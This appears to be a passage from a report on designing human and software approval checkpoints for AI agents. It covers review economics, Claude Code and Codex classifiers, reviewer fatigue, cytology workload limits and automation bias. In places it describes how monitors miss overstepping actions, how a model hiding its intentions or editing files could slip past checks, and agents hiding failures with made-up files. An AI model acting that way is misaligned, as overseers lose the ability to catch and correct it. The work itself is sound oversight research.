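One reply is that there are reasons to involve a person besides catching errors. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, list several, such as giving reasons, taking responsibility and treating the person affected with dignity. An interview with an Uber driver might be worth having for these reasons even if it rarely changed the outcome. But they share much of Green's skepticism. They think lawmakers often add a human without deciding what role that person should serve, and then fail to provide what the role requires. These other reasons also matter little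 for a checkpoint on an AI agent's purchases or deletions, which exists almost entirely to catch errors.

Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of AI*, accepts that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives, but argues that institutions can be designed to allow for this. Courts and elections already allow for officials failing. For AI, he suggests measures such as having several people decide together, limiting how long overseers serve and letting others review their work. The AI Act's two-person rule for biometric matches is a modest version of this, and it helps only if the second person doesn't simply trust the first.

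Whether human oversight can work depends largely on whether reviewers fail because they are human or because the checkpoint is bad. The people in Yan's experiment caught most of the actions that went too far, so Green's first argument is too strong if it means that oversight can never work. But he is still right to demand evidence. Most of the rules in the table concern whether a reviewer is qualified, informed and free to refuse, and none requires a company to find out how many errors its reviewers catch. Most of Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command even though they could see it and were free to refuse it.

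## Choosing which agent actions need a person

A company whose reviewers miss many errors can at least choose carefully what they review. The program that intercepts an agent's tool calls can let each one run, have other software check it, send it to a person, or refuse it. The purchasing agent could read stock levels freely, and software could compare each routine order with outstanding orders. A change to a supplier's bank details would wait for a person. The program would refuse any attempt to delete payment records, even when no reviewer was available.

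### What to look at in an action

The usual reason to involve a person is that an action is consequential, meaning that it could cause harm that is large, hard to reverse or borne by outsiders. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for companies from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, uses similar criteria. It recommends human approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions, unusual behavior (such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median) and anything above a limit the user has set.

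Reversibility can be hard to judge. An agent can reschedule a meeting but cannot unsend an email, and a database entry is easy to correct unless it has already triggered a sale. In one of IMDA's case studies, the software company Dayos lets its IT help-desk agent handle password resets and access requests without an engineer because the company regards them as fully reversible. But if the agent gives the wrong person access to a folder, withdrawing access later will not undo the disclosure of files that person has already read.

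Software can make some actions reversible. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a system that rolls back a coding agent's command if the approver blocks it. This works for files but not for a payment that has reached somebody else's bank.

Actions that affect other people deserve separate attention because those people never agreed to the risk. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes a manager at the health company Garner who lets software approve most of his agent's work, but not its emails or Slack messages.

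Departure from the user's request is the hardest feature to detect, because the command itself may look normal. Anthropic describes an agent that was told to "cancel my job." The agent searched a shared computing cluster and tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have been a colleague's. A checker therefore needs the user's instruction as well as the command. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tested whether software checkers could judge the same operation correctly when the authorization differed. Three checkers got both versions right in 4, 20 and 23 of 24 pairs.

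### When a review is worth its cost

Let *p* be the chance that an action is harmful, *H* the loss if it is, *c* the approver's catch rate and *r* the cost of the review, including delay. Without review, the average loss is *p* × *H*. The approver prevents a share *c* of it, so review pays when

*p* × *H* × *c* > *r*.

Suppose 0.5% of the purchasing agent's requests to change a supplier's bank details are wrong or fraudulent, each bad one would cost $40,000, and the approver catches 60% of them. Each review then prevents an average loss of 0.005 × $40,000 × 0.6 = $120. If a review costs $8, it would be worth doing even if bad requests were a tenth as common. With the original error rate but the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's testers, a review would still save about $27.

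Now suppose the company's customer service agent issues $30 refunds, and 1% of them are wrong. With the same catch rate, reviewing a refund is worth 18 cents, which pays for about 22 seconds of an employee's time at $30 an hour. A refund is twice as likely to be wrong as a change of bank details, but reviewing it is worth much less.

These figures are invented, and real companies will often have to guess *p* and *H*. The rule also treats each action separately, but an agent that has misread the refund policy could issue 5,000 wrong refunds overnight, costing the company $150,000. Reviewing every refund would still be wasteful, but the company could cap daily refunds and require a person's approval to exceed the cap.

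*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models a related problem, in which unreviewed errors lead to further errors. In its example of a low-stakes agent, the expected harm from an action is about a third of the cost of reviewing it. Under the rule above, none of these actions would need review, but the model's recommended review rate is about a fifth because mistakes spread. The model overstates the value of review, however, because it assumes that reviewers catch every error.

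An agent could also decide for itself when to ask. According to *Act or Escalate?* (2026), it should ask when its confidence falls below 1 − (the cost of a person's labor / the cost of an error). For the bank details, the threshold is 1 − 8/40,000, or 99.98%. The formula assumes the person is always right and the agent's confidence matches its accuracy. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) relaxes the first assumption, so that the agent asks less readily when its reviewer is unreliable. The second assumption is a bigger problem in practice, because an agent that has overlooked yesterday's toner order will be confident that it should order toner today.

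*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a simpler rule, which requires a person's approval when confidence is low, the action is irreversible or it exceeds a spending limit. This is easy to program, but the book counts purchases as irreversible, so all 400 of the purchasing agent's daily orders would go to a person. Unnecessary requests also do some harm, since reviewers become less reliable as their load grows, as *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) assumes in its model.

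### How Claude Code sorts actions

In auto mode, Claude Code first applies rules written by the user or the company. According to Anthropic, it checks for a rule forbidding the action, then one requiring a person's approval, then one allowing it. If no rule applies, Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit most files in the project folder. A second AI model, the classifier, reviews nearly everything else, including most shell commands and network requests.

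As Anthropic described it in March, the classifier has two stages. The first gives an instant yes or no and errs toward blocking. The second uses step-by-step reasoning to check whatever the first flagged. Adding the second stage cut the false refusal rate from 8.5% to 0.4% on 10,000 real actions, which meant far fewer interruptions. In return, Anthropic accepted a rise in the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on its 52 real cases of an agent overstepping.

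The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decision. It doesn't receive the results of the commands either, because a web page or file might contain hostile instructions. However, without those results, the classifier cannot determine where the agent found the name of a job that a command would delete.

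By default, the classifier blocks actions such as running downloaded code, changing live systems and destroying files that existed before the session. A user can lift many of these blocks by naming the action and what makes it dangerous. According to Anthropic, "you can force-push" does not permit the agent to overwrite a project's shared history unless the user also names the branch. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it.

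Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve sending private code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Companies can add absolute refusals of their own, but Anthropic warns that a developer's exception can override a company's "soft" block. To prevent this, a company can use a deny rule in its managed settings, which stops the action before it reaches the classifier and which the developer cannot override.

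If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If the user approves the action, auto mode turns back on. These prompts probably deserve more attention than ordinary ones, since the classifier has already blocked several actions. If nobody is there to answer, the blocked action does not run and the agent continues with other work.

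The biggest gap is actions that never reach the classifier. *Measuring the Permission Gate* tested an early version and found that 36.8% of the actions that changed something were edits to project files. When the agents lacked the expected command, they often got the same effect by editing a file. The harm depends on what an action does, although sorting actions by tool is convenient.

### Other ways to draw the line

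OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it can run commands without reaching the rest of the computer or the internet. A second agent reviews its requests to act outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 actions at OpenAI. Codex carried out 9,280 of them inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. In four of those cases Codex found a safer alternative, and in three it stopped to ask the user. Manual approval would have interrupted someone for all 720.

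Unlike Anthropic's classifier, Codex's reviewer sees the results of commands and can look up missing facts. This gives it a better chance of finding out who owns a job the agent is trying to delete, but also exposes it to text that might mislead it. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation says that Codex stops the current task after three refusals in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. A user can override a refusal for one exact action, but the reviewer checks that action again and may still refuse it.

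The table compares these products with Dayos's help desk and with CodeBuddy, Tencent's coding agent, both as IMDA describes them.

| System | Runs freely | Software checks | A person approves | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, auto mode | Reading, most edits in the project folder | Most shell commands and network requests | Whatever the user or company chooses | Deny rules, sending secrets outside |
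| Codex with Auto-review | Work inside the sandbox | Requests to leave the sandbox | Use of desktop apps | Commands and sites the company blocks |
| CodeBuddy | Reading | Commands, for signs of tampering | Edits, shell commands, network requests | Deny rules for outside tools |
| Dayos help desk | Password resets, access requests | None described | Fixes to failed connections and accounting settings | Changes to live systems, security and permissions |

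Tencent's CodeBuddy relies most on human approval, but one approval can also apply to later actions. Permission to edit files lasts for a whole session, and permission to run a shell command can be permanent within a project, so approving a command once may allow hundreds of later uses. CodeBuddy limits this risk by asking again when a familiar command looks suspicious.

Dayos sent about 60% of its tickets to the free route, 30% to an engineer and 10% to the forbidden route. It considered severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step, which matters because an approval given without time to consider the action is worth very little. On the free route, a reviewer checks a sample of tickets every two weeks instead of approving each one.

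IMDA's framework covers the same choices but doesn't define a threshold for high-stakes actions or a catch rate that approvers should reach. It does specify that the software should refuse an action when no approver is available. For example, if a command would delete the user's home folder, Claude Code prompts the person at the terminal, even in auto mode, and refuses the command if no one responds within two minutes.

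### Approving the plan or each step

Approving a plan takes far fewer reviews than approving each step. IMDA suggests letting people edit a plan as well as accept or reject it, which Claude Code allows. But approving a plan can catch only the errors in it. If the agent later departs from the plan, the approver won't catch it unless a person or an automated check also reviews the steps.

Agents sometimes depart from their plans, and IMDA lists this among their known failures. Suppose the approver accepts a plan to restock from the usual suppliers. One of them has no toner, so the purchasing agent finds a cheap seller online and pays in advance. If she were approving each step, she would at least see that payment, though it might be the three-hundredth request of the day. But step approval can miss a problem spread over several actions. If orders under $500 look routine to her, she may approve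 eight orders of $450 without noticing that the agent has spent $3,600.

A company can combine the two by turning the accepted plan into limits that software enforces, such as named suppliers, a maximum quantity of each item and a total budget. Orders within the limits go ahead, and any other order goes to a person. This would catch the unknown seller, the extra zero and, if the software adds up quantities, the repeated order, but not the wrong kind of toner from the right supplier.

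An agent can lose track of limits that are stated only in conversation. Claude Code's classifier will enforce an instruction such as "don't push", but it finds the instruction by rereading the conversation each time. Anthropic warns that the instruction can disappear when Claude Code condenses a long conversation, and recommends a deny rule for anyone who needs a guarantee.

### Replacing people with software

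The main argument for letting software approve most actions is that people do it badly. Anthropic's testers caught few dangerous commands and got worse as their sessions went on, while the classifier's performance stayed level. An employee who gets three requests instead of 720 also has time to read them. And a company can improve software for every user at once. After the safety firm Apollo Research attacked auto mode with synthetic cases, Anthropic strengthened it, and auto mode's miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

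The software still passes many harmful actions. OpenAI's reviewer missed about one in ten synthetic cases of an agent overstepping, and Anthropic's classifier missed about one in six real ones. Trębacz and colleagues say their reviewer does not protect against a model that hides its intentions. Such a model could make its request look harmless or do the damage inside the sandbox. Fewer interruptions also let agents do more work, so if the miss rate stays the same, total harm rises.

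Software cannot take responsibility for a decision. An engineer at the software company Gusto, who still checks changes to live systems by hand, told Vorwerck that "you're still responsible for what happens". But when people approve actions by reflex, their sign-off mostly gives the company somebody to blame, as Green argued about government algorithms. It would be fairer to hold whoever wrote the routing rules responsible, because that person decided which actions nobody would review. Where a law requires a human decision, as Arizona's does for insurance denials, the company cannot leave the decision to an agent.

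The commands that got past Anthropic's classifier were also harder for people to catch, so having a person check as well as the software may add less safety than it seems to. The testers refused about 5% of those commands, compared with 14.6% of the ones the classifier blocked. The agent and the software checking it may also make the same mistakes, especially if one company trained both. Hiding the agent's explanations from the checker helps only when those explanations would mislead it.

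In the case of the change of bank details, suppose software catches 89% of the bad requests, as the classifier did with the planted commands. The average remaining loss per request falls from $200 to $22. If the approver catches only 5% of what the software missed, her review is worth about $1.10, far less than the $8 it costs. But if she phones the supplier on a number already in the company's records, she gets information the software lacked. If that lets her catch 60% of the remaining bad requests, her review is worth $13.20, and the company should keep it.

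## How many requests one person can review

Phoning a supplier to confirm a change of bank details takes several minutes, so an approver who does it for every change has less time for other requests. A company therefore has to decide how many requests each approver can handle, as well as which ones to send. If it sends too many, approvers catch a smaller share of the bad requests, and they may not notice that they are missing more.

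### Why catch rates fall

In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying why radar operators in British aircraft were missing German submarines, as *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts. His experiments showed that people detect fewer brief signals the longer they watch. This decline typically appears within 20 to 35 minutes, and earlier in harder tasks, according to *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*. Klein and Feltmate (2025) review 75 years of research on it in *The vigilance decrement*.

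A company should not base its break schedule on those times. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a medical image, unlike a radar signal, stays on the screen until the reader moves on. An approver whose mind wanders can likewise look at the request again. The most direct evidence about approvers is still Anthropic's study, in which refusals of dangerous commands fell from 17% early in a session to 5% after 50 or more prompts.

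People are also more likely to miss things that are rare, even when they can search without a time limit. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a laboratory experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Someone who seldom finds a target tends to stop looking sooner and to want stronger evidence before reporting one.

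Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months they added 50 mammograms showing cancer and 50 normal ones to the ordinary work of 14 radiologists at an urban hospital, slowly enough that only about 1% of cases showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 mammograms in a laboratory session and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic.

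The clinic and the laboratory differed in how often cancer appeared, but the six radiologists also knew that the laboratory session was a study. The researchers argue, plausibly, that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real, but people may also try harder when they know someone is scoring them.

The purchasing agent's approvers see bad orders about as rarely as those radiologists saw cancers. Taking safe orders out of their queue should therefore help, both by giving them more time for each remaining order and by making bad orders a larger share of what they review.

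Feedback on earlier answers may matter too. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) describe experiments in which rarity made people more reluctant to report a target only if they were told after each answer whether it was right. An approver may get a rough version of this feedback when she approves hundreds of orders and nothing goes wrong.

Rushing makes reviews worse. *Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day* (Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2010) studied three screeners at an Indianapolis laboratory who checked Pap tests, which are slides of cervical cells, for signs of cancer. The screeners worked at their usual speed for three weeks, then as fast as they felt was safe for three more. For the last two weeks, the researchers asked them to go about 15% faster still.

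Between the first and last phases, the screeners' average workload rose from 87 to 118 slides a day, and their time per slide fell from 5.0 to 3.7 minutes. They reported 8.3% of slides as abnormal in the last phase, down from 10.4% in the first. Colleagues rescreened every slide and found that the rate of missed abnormalities had risen from 3.8% to 7.0%. That increase, from 11 missed slides to 21, could be due to chance (P = .08).

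The paper's figures for the last phase are also inconsistent. One table lists 300 abnormal slides out of 3,107, which is 9.7%, while the totals for the individual screeners give 8.6%. Each screener reported a smaller share of abnormal slides at the end than at the start, so the direction of the effect is probably right, but its size is uncertain.

In interviews afterwards, the screeners said they had saved time by treating slightly odd cells as normal and no longer discussing difficult cases with colleagues. Two of them worked to a timer. Occasionally they could not tell whether they had seen yeast on the current slide or two slides earlier. They had set themselves a quota, although the laboratory had not imposed one. Approvers with 400 orders to get through would probably take similar shortcuts, such as not opening the list of outstanding orders.

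Reviewers may also become less careful over months without being tired. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who reviewed code written by AI agents for public software projects. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. Comments per review fell by 22% between the earliest and latest tenths of those reviews. Over the same months, approval of human-written code in the same projects fell, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

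Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, but they cannot rule out that the agents' code improved, in which case more approvals and fewer comments would be reasonable. Overload from these reviews alone is a less convincing explanation, because half of the reviewers did 17 or fewer in seven months. If habit is the cause, a smaller daily queue would not solve the problem.

### A model of a tiring reviewer

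If reviewers get worse as they go on, sending them more requests can let more harm through. Emre Turan's June 2026 model, in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, shows how. The reviewer is perfectly reliable up to a certain number of reviews, called the capacity, and then gets steadily worse. Write *c* for the catch rate, *n* for the number of reviews so far and *K* for the capacity. Then

*c* = max[0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *K*)].

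A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews. The catch rate then falls to 60% by the 45th review and to 20% by the 65th, where it stays.

The simulation applies this formula to 125 actions by a coding agent. A program scores each action for risk and escalates those above a threshold to the reviewer. The rest run without review, including dangerous ones if the threshold is too high. If it is too low, the reviewer is worn out from approving harmless actions by the time a dangerous one arrives.

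When the reviewer's capacity is 25 actions, the least harm gets through if the program escalates 80 of the 125 actions (64%). Even then, 42% of the dangerous actions go ahead. If the program escalates all 125, 57% of the dangerous actions go ahead.

This is a simulation with no human reviewers. The result depends on the assumption that reliability falls with every review past the capacity, and Turan chose the rate of decline rather than measuring it. The simulated reviewer never recovers, so the model cannot show the effect of breaks. A person should have approved or blocked about two-thirds of the actions, far more than in most real queues. The model does show that escalating everything is not necessarily the cautious choice, but a company cannot use these numbers to set its own review limit.

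### Sixty reviews or four hundred

The purchasing agent's company has two approvers, who each have three hours a day for reviews, or 360 minutes in total. Suppose a proper check takes six minutes, because the approver has to look up outstanding orders, compare the quantity with past purchases and sometimes phone a supplier. Together they can then do 60 proper checks a day. If they review all 400 orders, they have 54 seconds for each.

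Assume they catch 60% of the bad orders they see in six-minute reviews and 15% in 54-second ones. These rates are close to those of Yan's participants and Anthropic's testers, but neither study measured the effect of review time. The table shows the average results for a day with four bad orders.

| What the approvers review | Time for each | Bad orders they see | Catch rate | Bad orders caught |
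|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 400 orders | 54 seconds | 4 | 15% | 0.6 |
| 60 well-chosen orders | 6 minutes | 3 | 60% | 1.8 |
| 60 orders picked at random | 6 minutes | 0.6 | 60% | 0.36 |

Reviewing 60 well-chosen orders catches three times as many bad ones as reviewing all 400, although one of the four bad orders goes unreviewed. But if the company picks the 60 at random, reviewing them for longer catches fewer bad orders than a quick look at all 400. At these catch rates, the 60 must include at least one bad order, on average, to do as well as reviewing all 400.

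The advantage also depends on how much the extra time helps. If the approvers could catch 45% of bad orders in 54 seconds, reviewing everything would work as well as reviewing the chosen 60. They might manage that for orders with an obvious extra zero, but probably not for repeated orders, which they can recognize only by looking up yesterday's purchases.

A third approver would add 30 reviews a day. The 340 orders that nobody reviews include one bad order, so reviewing 30 of them at random would catch a bad order about once every 19 working days. At $30 an hour, three hours of review would cost $90 a day, or about $1,700 for each bad order caught, which is hard to justify for toner.

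### The US limit on reading slides

US law has limited how many slides cytology staff may read since the reforms of 1988. According to Paxton (2010), in *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*, the reforms followed a newspaper report on cheap laboratories that gave screeners an incentive to rush. Under the current rule in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, nobody may examine more than 100 slides in 24 hours, even by working at two laboratories, or examine 100 in less than eight hours. The limit shrinks with the hours worked, so someone who reads slides for four hours may examine 50, an average of at least 4.8 minutes a slide.

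The figure of 100 is a maximum, and laboratories must not use it as a target. A supervisor sets each person's limit based on their accuracy, which is assessed partly by having someone re-examine a sample of the slides they called negative. The supervisor must reassess the limit at least every six months. The laboratory must also record how many slides each person examined and how many hours it took.

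Computer-assisted reading complicated the counting. A machine scans the slide and picks out small areas for the screener to look at, 22 in the most widely used system. The screener can report the slide as negative if those areas look normal, but has to examine the whole slide if anything looks abnormal. The regulation tells laboratories to follow the manufacturer's instructions for such machines. Paxton reports that in 2010 regulators settled on counting a slide as half if the screener looks only at the selected areas, and as one and a half if a full examination follows. A person could therefore read up to 200 computer-assisted slides in a day if none needed a full examination.

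The half-slide count may be too generous. By that count, screeners in the Indianapolis experiment averaged about 66 slides a day at normal speed and 83 in the last phase. Their accuracy seems to have fallen even though 83 is well under 100 and almost exactly what the rules allow for the 6.7 hours a day they spent reading. The trial behind the original allowance of 200 was also weak. According to Elsheikh and colleagues, its highest daily average, 230 slides, was scaled up to eight hours from the total of someone who read for 4.5 hours a day.

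The American Society of Cytopathology has since recommended a laboratory average of no more than 70 slides a day by the official count (Elsheikh, 2015). It also recommended that screeners fully examine at least 15% of computer-assisted slides, because doing fewer full examinations was one of the main ways they saved time.

There is little evidence that the legal limit itself works. Ann Moriarty, a pathologist whom Paxton interviewed, said the original numbers had no scientific backing. She still credited workload limits, along with other reviews, for much of the improvement since 1988, when some screeners had quotas of more than 200 slides a day without computer help. But laboratories made several other changes over the same period, and nobody seems to have isolated the effect of the limit.

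Most laboratories may not come near the limit. ASCP (2012), a pathology society's comments to a federal advisory committee, cites a study in which 59 of 67 New York laboratories reported rates below 70 slides a day and only three reported more than 90. A limit like this may stop the worst practices but have little effect on other laboratories.

Individual limits have not worked as well as the rule intends. Robert Bredt, a laboratory inspector, estimated that supervisors had set 95% to 99% of screeners at the legal maximum. He told Paxton that he had never seen a laboratory catch its own breach of the limits. Staff checked that nobody had exceeded 100 slides but did not adjust the limit for hours worked, which required a calculator. Approval software could adjust the limit automatically and stop sending requests when an approver reaches it.

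A company could also copy the idea of counting some items as more than one. If a change of bank details usually requires a phone call, it might count as three toner orders. A cap that counted them equally would encourage approvers to skip the call.

### Caps, minimum times, breaks and rotation

A daily cap is only one way to protect an approver's attention.

| Measure | What it can prevent | What it cannot prevent |
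|---|---|---|
| Daily cap, adjusted for hours | Overload and some haste | Careless approval of a short queue |
| Minimum time per request | Instant clicks | Waiting without reading |
| Breaks | Some of the decline during a session | Habits that build up over months |
| Rotation | Overfamiliarity with one agent | Mistakes by newcomers who don't know what is normal |

Approvers can wait out a minimum review time without reading, and the evidence is mixed on whether a delay helps even those who are trying. When researchers tested seven remedies for missed rare targets, forcing slower answers did not help, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, likewise report that a delay does not eliminate the problem. However, Caruso and colleagues cite another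 experiment in which forced delays reduced people's bias toward answering that nothing was there.

A short minimum review time may still be worthwhile for the most serious requests, because approvers then gain nothing by clicking immediately. For the rest, a cap on the number of requests, adjusted for hours worked, works better. It sets an average time per request, so an approver can handle an easy request in 20 seconds and spend the time she saves on a hard one. She could also spend that time idle, and the company would find out only by measuring the share of bad requests she catches.

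The cytology society recommends at least two 15-minute breaks and a half-hour lunch in an eight-hour shift, with no more than seven hours of reading. Screeners should not catch up on data entry during a break. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend shifts, enforced breaks and rotation between tasks for people who oversee AI agents. They draw on research in other fields and do not test these measures on approvers. Since Anthropic's testers were doing badly after 50 prompts, a company might try a break after 25 and measure whether it helps.

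Yu and colleagues suggest rotation so that no one person reviews too much of an agent's code. This fits their finding that approval rose with each reviewer's experience, but they did not test rotation. Rotation also has a drawback, because someone who has approved office supplies for a year knows that 40 boxes of toner is a lot, and a new reviewer may not. Two approvers could swap categories every few months and ask each other about unfamiliar orders.

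### When the queue is full

Suppose the purchasing agent sends 80 orders for review on a day when the approvers can check 60. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) recommend a maximum load for each reviewer. If requests exceed it, the system should slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers.

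The agent should hold each waiting order and continue with work that does not depend on it. When the queue reaches a set length, the software should stop accepting low-priority requests so that routine orders do not delay urgent ones. Approvers should see requests in order of urgency and possible harm. Requests should expire after a set time, because prices and stock levels change. The agent would then have to check the facts again and submit a new request.

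An expired request must not count as approved. If it did, 20 of the 80 orders would go out unread, and on a day with 200 requests, 140 would. The checkpoint would be weakest on the busiest days, which may be busy because something has gone wrong. For example, an agent that misreads the stock records may place far more orders than usual.

Waiting for approval can also be dangerous. If a security agent detects on a Saturday night that someone is using a stolen password, it should not have to wait until Monday to act. The company can authorize the agent in advance to suspend the account, since an employee can easily restore it, while always requiring approval to delete the account.

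A cap delays ordinary work, which is the more common objection to it. Without one, however, overloaded approvers may read less, and nobody will see that happening. Having no cap does not guarantee speed either. The reviewers Yu and colleagues studied took a median of 3.9 hours to respond in their earlier reviews and 13.5 hours in their later ones, while leaving fewer comments. With a cap, the company can at least see from the queue that it needs more approvers or fewer requests.

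If the company does neither, employees will probably try to bypass the checkpoint, like the users in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* who turned off approval to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. A cap of 60 reviews will last only if the company also cuts the number of orders that need one. If all 400 still required approval, 340 would be left over on the first day, and someone would soon feel pressure to approve them in bulk.

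## What the approver sees and does before signing

Of all the purchasing agent's requests, a change of supplier bank details can do the most damage, and six minutes is enough to review one only if the approver can see what matters. In this invented example, the agent has read an email about new bank details for Northgate Paper, a supplier that the company pays about $40,000 a month. The approver receives this request:

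| Part of the request | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Exact action | In Northgate's supplier record, replace the account ending 4471 with one ending 9026, at a different bank |
| Effects | Friday's payment of $40,000 and all later payments go to the new account |
| Can it be undone? | The record, at any time. A payment, probably not |
| Instruction it serves | The finance manager's standing instruction to "keep supplier details up to date". No employee asked for this change |
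| Evidence | Monday's email and the attached letter, with links. Software adds that the sender's address differs by one letter from the address on file |
| What the agent is unsure of | Whether the sender works for Northgate |
| Alternatives | Keep the old account and pay as usual, or hold Friday's payment until Northgate confirms |

The approval request should show the exact action from the tool call, since that is what will run. If the request described the action only as "update Northgate's details", the approver could not tell whether the agent was also changing the phone number. Her approval should cover only the call she was shown, so the agent has to ask again if it later changes the account number.

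The effects need their own line because editing one field in a database looks harmless. Separating the record from the payment also shows the approver how long she has to act. She can correct the record at any time, but she must do it before Friday to save the money.

The approver should see the instruction in the words of whoever gave it. Here those words only weakly support the agent's action, because a manager who wants up-to-date records has not asked anyone to redirect $40,000. The agent should also state specifically what it is unsure of. If it says it doesn't know whether the sender works for Northgate, the approver knows whom to phone, while "90% confident" would give her nothing to act on. She still can't treat the statement as complete, because an agent can't list what it has overlooked.

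An approver can refuse more easily when she has alternatives. If her only choices are to approve or refuse, she may worry that refusing will leave Northgate unpaid. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that for consequential steps, the software could offer several options instead of one recommendation to accept or reject.

### Checking the agent's account against something else

The agent might summarize all this as "Northgate has moved banks. A letter is attached, and a payment is due on Friday." The first sentence is a guess based on an email, but it is worded as a fact, just like the second sentence, which is true.

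The approver therefore needs a way to open the original email. The software should fetch it from the mail server, because a file supplied by the agent may not be the original. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents hid their failures by substituting one source for another or making up files. They also recommend comparing an agent's summary of its work with the raw log of its actions.

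Access to the underlying documents helps only if the approver reads them. The minister in *McQueen* had the letters in the same binder as the summary and apparently never read them. Experienced people take shortcuts too. According to Mitchell and colleagues, developers who supervise coding agents tend to assume that an agent will do what its plan says and that code is correct if it passes its tests.

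For this reason, the screen should already show the most important comparison. The approver sees the warning about the sender's address whether or not she opens the email, and the warning comes from a program that took no part in the agent's decision. But the program finds only the problems that someone thought to look for. It would miss a fraudster who had broken into Northgate's real email account, and the approver would need to read the email and make a phone call to catch him.

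### How strongly a recommendation pulls

A request for approval is also a recommendation, because the agent has already selected the action. Automation bias can therefore affect the approver before she reads any evidence.

*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced group fell from 82% to 46%.

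The purchasing agent's approvers have seen far more than ten good suggestions in a row, so they have more reason to trust the next one. But the radiologists had no real patients to worry about.

Other research suggests the effect may be smaller at work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that many of the experiments showing automation bias had used paid online workers on unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts did tasks that matched their own jobs, the evidence for bias was much weaker or absent. The mammogram experiment is an exception, since reading mammograms is part of a radiologist's job. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that the bias seems to vary in size with the task, the interface and whether people are held accountable. A company can choose the interface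 even if it can't do much to change the task.

### Judging first

One remedy is to have people form their own view before they see the AI's suggestion. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), 199 people looked at pictures of meals and chose an ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the best one 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to decide first and could then revise their answer. The rest had to either click to see the suggestion or wait 30 seconds for it.

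When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion immediately followed it 64% of the time. Those who faced one of the three obstacles followed it 48% of the time, a fairly small effect (Cohen's *d* = 0.36). They picked the right ingredient in 27% of these cases, compared with 8% for people who saw the suggestion immediately. People who had no AI picked it in 49%, so the obstacles restored only about half of the lost accuracy. Deciding first was not detectably better than clicking or waiting.

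The obstacles did not improve overall accuracy. Participants chose the right ingredient 57% of the time with an obstacle and 56% without one. If they did much better when the AI was wrong, they must have done slightly worse when it was right, scoring roughly 67% instead of 72%. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) also notes that such methods make people rely less on correct advice.

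Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on the consequences of each mistake. It probably is for bank details, because a missed fraud costs $40,000, while doubting a genuine change leads to a phone call. It may not be for toner. A 30-second wait on each of the 60 selected orders would take 30 of the approvers' 360 minutes a day, and the same wait on all 400 orders would take 200.

Judging first is hard to apply fully to an agent's action, because the approver has to see the action to approve it. The software can still hold back the agent's reasons and recommendation until she has recorded an answer. That record can also help measure automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' use of AI, describes measuring this bias by counting how often wrong advice makes someone abandon a correct judgment, which requires knowing what the person thought before seeing the advice.

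Results from experiments about meals may not carry over to more serious decisions. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged whether psychiatric patients were likely to become violent. Three methods of forcing them to think did not reduce the influence of the AI's recommendations, particularly on people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who may be the approvers most in need of help.

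### Being made to answer a question

Software can also ask the approver a question and wait for an answer. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues tested this on AI plans in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), one of the experiments closest to an agent's approval checkpoint. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI-written plan and a draft based on it. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step.

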